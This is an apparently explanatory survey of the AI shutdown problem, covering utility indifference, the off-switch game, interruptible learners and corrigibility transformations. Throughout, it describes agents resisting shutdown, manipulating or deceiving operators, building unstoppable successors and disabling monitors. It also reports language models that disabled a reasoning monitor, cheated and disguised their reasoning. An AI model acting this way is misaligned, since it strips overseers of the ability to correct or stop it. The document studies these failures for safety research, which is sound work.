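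One early proposal used the example of a machine that doesn't mind being destroyed if a backup copy exists. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a backup. On average, being on is worth 2 to it and being off is worth 1. To make these equal, the designers add 1 to the value of being off, both with and without a backup.

| Outcome | Original utility | Adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|
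| On, with a backup | 2 | 2 |
| On, without a backup | 2 | 2 |
| Off, with a backup | 2 | 3 |
| Off, without a backup | 0 | 1 |

The averages now match, but only until the machine checks whether it has a backup. If it finds none, staying on is worth 2 and being off is worth 1, so it has a reason to resist. If it finds one, being off is worth 3, so it would rather be switched off.

The commenter responded by proposing to keep adjusting the utility of being off as the machine learned more. Armstrong objected that if the machine's utility function changed predictably, people could exploit it by trading back and forth with it at its expense. A machine that could rewrite itself would remove the adjustment to eliminate this weakness. It might also avoid learning certain facts because they would change its goals.

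The commenter replied that the utility function didn't have to change, because it could contain a permanent rule that being off is worth the same as being on. Only the value the rule produced would change. The commenter added that a woman may want different things after she becomes pregnant without any change in her utility function. Armstrong maintained that designers had to apply the rule in a "cunning way" or new information would break it, and the backup example supports him. His formal version compares only futures with the same history up to the event that determines whether the machine is destroyed.

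### What has to stop

Tyler thought that building a machine that could switch itself off at a set time was "reasonably tractable", but he saw that designers would first have to specify what to switch off. Suppose the gold-mining machine has built ten smaller machines and hired forty firms to dig for it. If somebody switches off the original machine, the smaller machines and the firms under contract will keep working, and the planet will be in much the same danger as before.

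The machine can create this problem without planning for its own shutdown, because helpers also let it mine more gold. If it expects people to try to stop it, it has a further reason to spread its sensors and equipment among its helpers. Tyler compared this to Richard Dawkins's extended phenotype, the idea that an organism's genes have effects beyond its body, as when a beaver builds a dam. He suggested that the machine should treat the machines it builds as part of its own body and make sure they are switched off too. He also suggested that it should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop.

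This would work better for the ten machines than for the forty firms, which might refuse. It is also hard to know where the list of helpers should end. The machine may have written software for a customer or persuaded a government to change its mining laws, and either could keep having effects after the machine stopped.

Designers must also define "off". Tyler considered a rule that the machine must take no positive action after a certain date. Even if designers could define a positive action, a machine following the rule might destroy itself to make sure it stayed off. Tyler's extreme example was a machine that used a nuclear bomb, but even a less violent method would leave its owners with nothing to repair or reuse. The only solution he could suggest was to specify the off state in laborious detail.

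*Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes the aim as an agent that people can safely shut down or suspend to disk (save its state to restart it later), so a machine that destroyed itself would not qualify.

### Caring about what happens afterwards

Tyler also described a dilemma about how far ahead the machine should look. If it gives weight to what happens after its switch-off date, it has a reason to control that period in advance through helpers and contracts. But a machine that gave no weight to anything after 2100 could leave its problems for later, and would have no reason to prevent its waste from poisoning people in 2101. Tyler compared this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection pushes the harmful effects of genes into later life. He noted that the dilemma arises only if the machine has some idea when it will be turned off,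 so designers might avoid it by leaving the date to people's whims.

Tyler's main suggestion was a winding-down period before shutdown, during which the machine's utility would depend on not doing the things that used to earn it utility. The gold-mining machine would get its best score by mining nothing, so it would have a reason to call off its contractors. He hoped that a machine doing nothing when it was switched off would continue to do nothing.

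Whether such a scheme works depends on how the machine regards the winding-down period before it begins. Critics argue that a machine that wants gold now, but knows it will soon want to stop mining, might delete its list of contractors so that it couldn't call them off later. Defenders reply that the machine would have a single utility function throughout, and that this function would value a complete stop at the end. The machine would therefore keep the list so that it could call off the contractors.

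The defenders' reply is sound for a machine with a function that makes it value stopping on time. Such a machine has a reason to help its operators, which also answers the worry that it would deceive them to avoid being switched off. But the function has to give a proper stop more weight than the gold the machine could get by cheating, and it has to recognise an incomplete stop.

Defenders of a planned shutdown still think it is much easier to build in than everything people value, because stopping is one of the simplest things a machine can do. Critics answer that even a person could quickly think of ways to keep influencing the world after a known date, so a more intelligent machine surely could too. They conclude that getting it to respect the spirit of the shutdown might be almost as hard as giving it good values in general. The two sides disagree partly about whether a shutdown only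 has to end the program's own activity, which may be simple, or must also end everything the program has set in motion, which is not simple.

### From informal proposals to the formal problem

Some of these points reappeared when researchers defined the shutdown problem formally. Soares and colleagues counted building new agents that lack a shutdown button as a form of resistance, which covers part of Tyler's worry about helpers. They also required that the machine not bring about its own shutdown, which limits how far designers can solve the problem by making shutdown attractive. With a button, the machine does not have to decide for itself whether its year is over and its match complete, though it could still doubt whether anyone had really pressed the button.

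These similarities don't show who influenced whom. Omohundro credited Shulman with the objection, and Tyler openly responded to Omohundro. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) cites Omohundro's paper on AI drives but neither the March 2008 talk nor Tyler's essay, even though Armstrong and Tyler both proposed making a machine value the two outcomes equally.

Tyler's last difficulty is that owners may not want to switch a machine off, whereas the formal problem assumes that somebody is willing to press the button. He advised owners to switch off and inspect their machines regularly, but admitted that they would have a strong motive not to, because the machines would be so useful. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant warned that an AI could work its way so far into society that turning it off would cause a disaster. The reply was that this might happen if people let it.

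They may well let it if stopping is expensive. A company that switched its machine off for inspection one day a week would lose about a seventh of its output, while a rival that did so one day a month would lose about a thirtieth.

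## Utility indifference and the 2015 shutdown problem

Tyler worried about owners who would not want to switch a machine off, but Armstrong's 2010 paper begins with people who are ready to destroy theirs. They have put explosives around an AI whose goals they don't fully understand, and a guard with a detonator watches for any hint of betrayal. Armstrong accepted that this might not stop a very intelligent AI, which would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard first. He wanted to remove the AI's reason for doing so.

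Armstrong needed a method that worked even if the utility function was too complicated for anyone to follow. Making the AI value its own destruction as highly as a successful betrayal would require programmers to know how much it valued betrayal, and if they knew that, they could simply set the value to zero. In Armstrong's scheme, the detonator makes a quantum measurement that almost always comes out as 1, and only a 1 sets off the explosives. For each possible history up to the measurement, the designers add a constant to the utility of every future that follows a 1, so that these futures are worth the same on average as those that follow a 0.

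Suppose betrayal is worth 100 to the AI, destruction is worth nothing, and disarming the explosives would cost it 5. The guard will press the detonator if the AI betrays people openly, and the detonator works 999 times in 1,000. Without the adjustment, the AI disarms the explosives:

- Betray people openly: 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.1
- Disarm the explosives first: 95

With the adjustment, destruction is worth as much as survival would have been:

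- Betray people openly: 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 100 = 100
- Disarm the explosives first: 95

The AI now leaves the explosives alone, and the guard can blow up the AI. Armstrong proved that until the measurement, an agent with the adjusted function makes the same decisions whatever the probability of a 1. It behaves as if the detonator will fail, even if it knows that the detonator works.

The adjustment covers only the explosives. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one commenter pointed out that the guard might also telephone the power plant, so the AI would still avoid alarming the guard and would keep cooperating until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least neutralise the other countermeasures first, giving people time. In the paper, he also warned that an AI that rewrites itself could keep the adjustment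 but place more value on betrayal in situations where the measurement never happens.

### Three steps and five conditions

In 2015 Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, replaced the explosives with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again after seeing whether they pressed it.

The programmers have written two utility functions. Normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to describe what they want the agent to do. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. Shutdown utility, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

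1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises normal utility.

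Soares and colleagues assume someone has already written a good shutdown utility, though they call this unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby. Dismantling the unfinished building could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

The simplest combination uses normal utility if nobody presses the button and shutdown utility if somebody does. After a press, the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on, so it shuts down, which satisfies the first condition. Whether the agent interferes with the button beforehand depends on the size of the shutdown reward.

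### Too little reward and too much

The agent will give up other reward to make a button press less likely if the shutdown reward is low enough (Theorem 1 of the paper), or more likely if the shutdown reward is high enough (Theorem 2).

To prove them, let r be the shutdown reward and V the normal utility that the agent gets if it leaves the button alone and nobody presses it. The chance of a press is then p. The agent can also interfere, which lowers its normal utility by c and changes the chance of a press to q. Its expected utilities are:

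- Leave the button alone: (1 − p)V + pr
- Interfere: (1 − q)(V − c) + qr

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from interfering:

(p − q)(V − r) − (1 − q)c

For Theorem 1, suppose that interfering makes a press less likely, so p > q. The gain is then positive when r < V − (1 − q)c/(p − q). For Theorem 2, suppose that interfering makes a press more likely, so q > p. The gain is then positive when r > V + (1 − q)c/(q − p). So however large c is, the agent interferes if r is low enough in the first case or high enough in the second.

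Suppose normal utility is 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can distract them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 percent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 percent. Either action lowers normal utility to 9 but leaves the shutdown reward unchanged. The agent distracts them if the shutdown reward is below 10 − 0.9/0.4, or 7.75, and provokes them if the reward is above 10 + 0.1/0.4, or 10.25.

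| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Distract the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

A reward of 10 avoids both problems. The safe range is lopsided because interfering reduces only the agent's normal utility, which it receives only if nobody presses the button. The agent will therefore probably incur this loss if it distracts the programmers from pressing the button, but not if it provokes them into pressing it.

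The range also narrows as the agent loses less utility by interfering. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the range runs only from 9.775 to 10.025. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to distract or provoke people at a smaller loss, so designers have less room for error with more capable agents, which are the ones that worry them most.

A reward that was chosen perfectly can become wrong later. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If the agent's normal utility rises from 10 to 15, the safe range rises to 12.75 to 15.25, and an agent with a reward of 10 starts to resist shutdown. If its normal utility falls to 5, the same reward is too high, and the agent tries to get itself shut down.

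### A reward that adjusts itself

Tyler had suggested keeping the two utilities equal at all times. Soares and colleagues did this with a variation on Armstrong's method. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives shutdown utility plus a compensation term, f(a), which depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here, E means the expected value, given what comes after the vertical bar. The first part of the term pays the agent whatever it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. After a press, its expected total is therefore the same as if there had been no press:

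E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a]

In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and distracting or provoking the programmers is worth 9. These values hold for any shutdown reward, so nobody has to guess the right one. The agent still shuts down after a press. Its first action has fixed the compensation by then, so its last action can affect only shutdown utility.

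Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will never give up any normal utility just to change the chance that someone presses the button. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes only normal utility and believes nobody will press it. This behavior leads to two serious failures, even though it looks like what the designers wanted.

### Betting on the button

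Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

- Watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Build the arm: 1 × 10 = 10

The second figure is 10 because the agent considers only cases where nobody presses the button. Once it has built the arm, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads. After tails, the compensation term gives the agent the same 10. The arm doesn't change the coin's odds, so the agent will still shut down half the time.

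An agent that can't reach its button could get the same benefit by committing to do something destructive whenever it is disappointed, so that people shut it down. Conversely, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it gets something it values highly, it has a reason to change that tendency, possibly by manipulating them.

A LessWrong commenter had raised nearly the same objection to Armstrong's 2010 scheme, with an agent that holds a lottery ticket and plans to die if it loses. Armstrong answered that his method compares only futures with the same history up to the quantum measurement. By the time a losing agent triggers the detonator, it has already lost the lottery whatever the measurement shows, so its compensation is the value of surviving after that loss. The commenter withdrew the objection. The 2015 design is vulnerable because it treats the button press as the random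 event, and an agent can make the press depend on a coin or a lottery.

The Arbital entry on utility indifference describes a different design, without a compensation term, that has a similar fault. The agent always gives a weight of 75 percent to futures in which the button is not pressed and 25 percent to futures in which it is, whatever the real chances are. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if it hits, and will then plan as if the chance of a hit were only 25 percent. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and expect a 75 percent chance of winning.

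### Machines built without a switch

The other failure concerns the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery on a building site. Software that stops the machines safely when the shutdown button is pressed takes slightly longer to write, which lowers normal utility from 10 to 9.99. Without this feature, the machines would keep running after a press and do damage, giving a shutdown utility of −1,000, compared with 0 if they stopped safely.

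- Machines that stop: after a press, 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99
- Machines that don't stop: after a press, −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10

To save effort, the agent builds machines that nobody can stop. The compensation term fully offsets the damage, so the size of the damage doesn't affect the agent's choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however large the damage.

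The agent has no reason to keep its own shutdown code either. According to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein traced the fault to the minus sign in front of shutdown utility. Because of that sign, anything that makes shutdown go worse also increases the compensation. If designers try to avoid this by having the agent recalculate its compensation as it goes, but the agent doesn't anticipate future recalculations, it will disapprove of what its future self will do and may try to prevent it.

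This failure matters a great deal for the unplugging objection. The agent in this example never resists the button and would pass any test for resistance. But by the time somebody presses the button, the agent may have filled the site with machines that the button doesn't control.

Soares and colleagues thought that better reasoning about cause and effect might prevent the strange bets. They were less hopeful about the successors, because the fourth and fifth conditions conflict. An agent that maximised only normal utility would take the shortcut with the machinery, so an agent that must behave the same way until the switch is pressed has to take it too. Designers would have to decide how much normal utility the agent should sacrifice to keep the switch working. "As much as necessary" is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still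 shut down.

Soares et al. (2015) concluded in *Corrigibility* that the shutdown problem was wide open, and they doubted that making an agent uncertain about its goals would solve it. Armstrong (2015) applied indifference to a related problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, in which an agent that learns its values from people has a reason to manipulate what they teach it.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

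A machine that learns by trial and error may come to avoid its off switch without understanding what the switch is. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

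Their solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning the best way to act in a future without interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards. The best action outside is to carry a box in, so a Q-learning robot keeps valuing the trip at 1 however often people interrupt it. Sarsa, another method, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is a forced shutdown, so the estimated value of the trip falls to 0.5 and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making Sarsa learn from the action the robot would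 have chosen without the interruption.

Their proofs require the robot to keep exploring everything it can do, which it can't if people always interrupt it in the same place. They therefore let some button presses have no effect at first, but the chance that a press works must rise towards certainty over time. In one schedule they give, that chance is 1 − k/log(t) after t steps, where k is a constant no greater than 1. If k is 1, about one press in fourteen still fails after a million steps. Designers can choose a much smaller k, but a press could still fail in an emergency.

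Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any predictable environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The Arbital entry points out that these agents accept interruptions because they calculate as if they will always take the best action, and so cannot represent the possibility that somebody will stop them. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, understands what happens when someone pulls its plug, and a generally intelligent machine probably would too.

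Orseau and Armstrong left other questions open. They didn't know whether every learning method could be made safe, and gave policy search as an example of one that might not be. Policy search adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and developers now use methods of this kind to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong also thought that a machine that people stop every night at 2 a.m. should prepare for the interruption. This might require a completely different solution, because their agents act as if no interruption is coming.

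Another problem arises when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road, even though his controls still work perfectly. This can happen even if each car uses a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own, because Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions. They proved that agents can avoid the problem if they observe each other's actions and their updates don't depend on the interruptions. Agents that observe only their own actions must be able to detect interruptions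 and discard the experience gathered during them.

### The "big red button"

Orseau and Armstrong wrote in their abstract that an operator might need "to press the big red button", and journalists took up the phrase. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* (2016) said that a Google laboratory did the study "to make sure we can pull the plug" on self-learning machines. Newsweek presented the button as Google's answer to the worry that nobody could switch off the first machine to surpass humans. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) said the research was about "ensuring that humans will always stay in charge of machines".

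The researchers' own institutions described the work more carefully. The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) described a method for safely and repeatedly interrupting one type of learning agent. *New paper* (2016), from MIRI, the institute where Soares and Yudkowsky worked, called the method a new angle on corrigibility.

El Mhamdi and colleagues called the press's description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. The headlines suggested that Google had supplied a way to stop a dangerous AI, but Orseau and Armstrong had assumed that people already had a button and would know when to press it.

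### Obedience is not enough

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what else has to be true for a shutdown button to protect people. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might talk the person out of ending the conversation, or open a new chat window after being told to stop. They set out three requirements:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks for a shutdown, the system and any agents it has created shut down.
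- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down does not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility, which they set at zero.

A system that meets all three conditions provably can't harm the person on average. Whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the person asks the system to stop and it does. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is no worse than neutral.

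These requirements closely match the premises of the unplugging objection. Vigilance is a strict form of the notice premise, and it also requires the person to act. Obedience covers whether the machine resists and whether a shutdown order works. Caution covers a system that makes itself indispensable, like the computer that runs air traffic control.

Carey and Everitt then showed that utility indifference meets a slightly weaker version of these requirements if the agent's normal goal already leads it to keep the person vigilant, if its first action never leaves it unable to obey, if every instruction always has some chance of being given, and if shutting down is never harmful. These are strong assumptions, and the second rules out the machines on the building site, which were the main problem.

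They found that causal indifference, a later proposal that Jessica Taylor described in 2016, does better. The agent evaluates each plan in two imagined worlds, one in which something outside its control holds the button up and one in which something presses it. In the coin example, the coin lands heads half the time in both worlds, with or without the arm, so the arm is useless. On the building site, with equal weight on the two worlds, machines that stop score 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and machines that don't stop score 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the agent builds machines that stop.

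Causal indifference still doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt's proof that it works assumes that such agents will leave the person vigilant and won't make shutdown harmful. The Arbital entry mentions another worry, about a related rule that Taylor devised with Chris Olah. Because people press buttons for reasons, an agent that ignores the connection between a press and its causes might come to treat the actual world as very improbable.

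Carey and Everitt also proposed a method in which the agent does its task as well as it can while meeting all three requirements. The method will find a course of action that meets them if one exists. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to what the person really values. Designers who could specify those values could tell the agent to maximise them, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledged this problem and suggested approximations, such as training agents to explain their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

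### Acting as if refusal were free

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Koen Holtman returned to compensation, using a term meant to cancel the expected effect of a change to the agent's goals. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), Hudson objects that this approach, like the work on interruptible learners, has problems once the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself and its shutdown signals.

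Hudson first published an alternative in October 2025. It starts by giving the agent an easy way to refuse shutdown. An agent that can refuse without effort has no reason to put effort into disabling the button or deceiving its operators. The next step is to predict how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused every shutdown request. The agent receives that prediction as its reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts shutdown.

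Suppose an agent wants to reach a target, and the direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The agent can instead take a detour to a button that disables these requests. The first column of figures below shows what each choice might be worth under the original goal, and the second shows the rewards after Hudson's change, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
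|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | **10** | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | **10.1** |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent takes the direct route and accepts shutdown if asked. It receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying on to collect them. The predictions still take the future into account, which lets the agent pursue long-term projects.

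Like the compensation term, the transformed goal rewards the agent as if it had kept running. But Hudson's predictions are about what would happen if the agent refused to shut down, not what is likely to be true if nobody presses the button. An agent that built the mechanical arm, got tails and refused to shut down would still have got tails, so it gains nothing by building the arm.

Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal, as long as the goal doesn't include keeping itself unchanged. The agent also performs as well as the original would until somebody asks it to change or shut down. The comparison assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has, which means that people don't treat the agent differently because of its goal. If the agent could disable the button without setting back its goal, it would have no reason not to, so the designers must make sure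 that interfering always sets its goal back at least slightly.

Successors need an extra penalty for creating agents that won't accept shutdown. Hudson's proof assumes that the designers already have a list of every action that would create such an agent. This is a large assumption because the list would be hard to make, just as Tyler found it hard to list everything a gold-mining machine had set in motion.

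Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw they intended to cheat. When the instructions mentioned a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the instructions also gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent. They still cheated about 92 percent of the time, because the change affects only how a system responds to shutdown. Hudson gave them the goal in a prompt rather than through training, so the results show that they could follow the instruction but don't establish that they would keep the goal under pressure.

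A trained system would also be able to refuse shutdown, and people would be relying on its training to keep it from doing so. Hudson's guarantee applies only to shutdown requests sent through channels that the designers have approved. In one of Hudson's simulations, the intended behaviour is for the agent to accept an approved shutdown signal and disable an unapproved one. If the designers forget to approve the power cable as a channel, an agent that behaves exactly as intended may have a reason to stop somebody from pulling the plug.

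## The off-switch game

An agent built on utility indifference learns nothing about its goal when somebody presses its shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that treats the press as evidence. The machine's goal is to do what a person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. If she wants to stop it, it has probably misjudged what she wants, so letting her stop it serves its goal.

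### Acting, stopping and asking

The machine is considering a single action, which has a value of U to the person. She knows U, though she can't describe her preferences well enough for anyone to program them in. The machine knows only how probable each value of U is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. The result is worth U.
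- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If she allows the action, the result is worth U. If she switches the machine off, the result is worth 0.

Suppose she judges perfectly. She allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the machine off if U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. On average, that is E[max(U, 0)]. A machine that doesn't ask has to choose between acting and switching itself off without knowing U, and the better of those options is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

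Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The machine's gain from deferring to the human can't be negative. If the machine would otherwise act, the gain is the average harm she prevents by stopping bad actions. If it would otherwise switch itself off, the gain is the average benefit of the good actions she allows. As long as the machine thinks U, the action's value to her, could be either positive or negative, the gain is more than zero and deferring is its best option.

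For example, say the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

- Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine gains 4 by deferring, because she removes a 40 percent chance of losing 10.

In decision theory, the value of information is the average benefit of learning something before making a choice, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the machine's reasoning is exactly analogous. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out a 1967 proof by I. J. Good, who later warned that a machine could choose the people in charge of its switch. Good showed that free information can't make a decision worse on average if the decision maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly.

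### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer at a rate of e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the machine defers only while e is below 0.4. If e is 0.5, her decision is no better than a coin toss and deferring is worth only 1, so the machine has a reason to disable the switch.

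The 0.4 limit on the human's error rate is also the probability that the action is bad. When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that favours acting will defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would make by going ahead. As the machine becomes more confident that the action is good, it gains less by asking and tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain | Defers if the error rate is below |
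|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | never |

A machine that is certain about what matters gains nothing by asking a human whether to act, even if her judgment is perfect. If there is any chance that she will stop a good action by mistake, the machine does better to disable the switch. Omohundro's chess robot is in this position because it is certain that winning games is what matters.

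Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the machine must also lose nothing by asking. In the 60 percent case, the machine would still ask if the delay reduced its payoff by 3, but in the 99 percent case it would act at once to avoid losing 0.2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear objective, and the toddler is unlikely to understand what is wrong with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch".

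For adults, they used a model in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that the person allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12 percent of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45 percent of the time. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring is:

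Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

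With advanced AI, people may not judge best when the stakes are high, though it would be reassuring if they did. Someone who can easily tell that a hotel is too expensive may have no idea whether a plan to redesign a power grid is safe, even though far more depends on the plan.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the normal distribution and the formula for mistakes. They showed that the machine's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and how reliably the person judges it in each case.

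Whether the machine should defer depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. Suppose the person in the example stops a good action with probability v and allows a bad one with probability m. Deferring is worth 6(1 − v) − 4m, which is more than 2 when 4(1 − m) exceeds 6v. If she never stops a good action, the machine loses nothing by asking her, even if she misses most of the bad ones. If she catches every bad action but also stops more than two thirds of the good ones, the machine has a reason to bypass her.

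An overcautious operator therefore weakens the machine's incentive to allow shutdown more than a careless one does. This complicates the anticipation reply, which encourages people to switch a machine off before they have proof that anything is wrong. The more often they do so without good reason, the less such a machine will defer to their next decision.

### The price of doubt

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a company that sells a robot to customers whose preferences it knows only roughly. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. When a robot has many possible plans, asking for approval helps only if it knows enough to propose a good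 one.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens as the robot learns. A person gives the robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, from which it infers what she wants. If its model of her is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her wishes does at least as well as one that always obeys. It does better if she makes mistakes, but only by disobeying some of her orders. In simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

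The results were less encouraging when the robot's model was wrong. A robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed her less often than it should have. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommended erring towards a model that is too complicated. They also suggested a way for the robot to check its model. A robot that estimates her wishes by choosing whatever makes her orders look most reasonable should nearly always obey her first order. If it is about to refuse that order, it can conclude that its model is probably missing something and obey.

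*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that estimates a person's preferences from what she tells it. If she is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about its estimate. Designers should therefore avoid learning methods that produce a single best guess with no measure of how far off it might be.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

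Soares and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that uncertainty would not make a machine accept correction. In their deliberately simple example, programmers tell a machine to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to stop it if necessary by saying they are dissatisfied. The machine doesn't know what satisfies people most, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. When the programmers see it drugging people and try to turn it off, it resists, because they will be more satisfied once drugged. The machine is uncertain only about which drug to use and never doubts the mistaken instruction.

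Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. It imagines a machine that thinks one of three goals is correct and that people know which one. It starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the goal must be one of the other two. Suppose those two are equally likely and require very different actions. The machine's options might then look like this:

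- Pursue a compromise between the two goals: 50
- Shut down and let people pursue the correct goal: 70
- Avoid shutdown, find out which goal is correct and pursue it: 100

With only the first two options, the machine shuts down, even though it could achieve more than people if it knew the right goal. The third option removes its reason to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this possibility as an important limitation of their game, in which the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision about the switch. If it has other sources, it may disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

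The machine defers to people only because it believes that their behaviour reflects the correct goal, and if that is true, it can learn the goal by watching them. If designers persuaded it that it can't learn any more because people's behaviour reveals nothing, it would have no reason to expect them to do better than it would.

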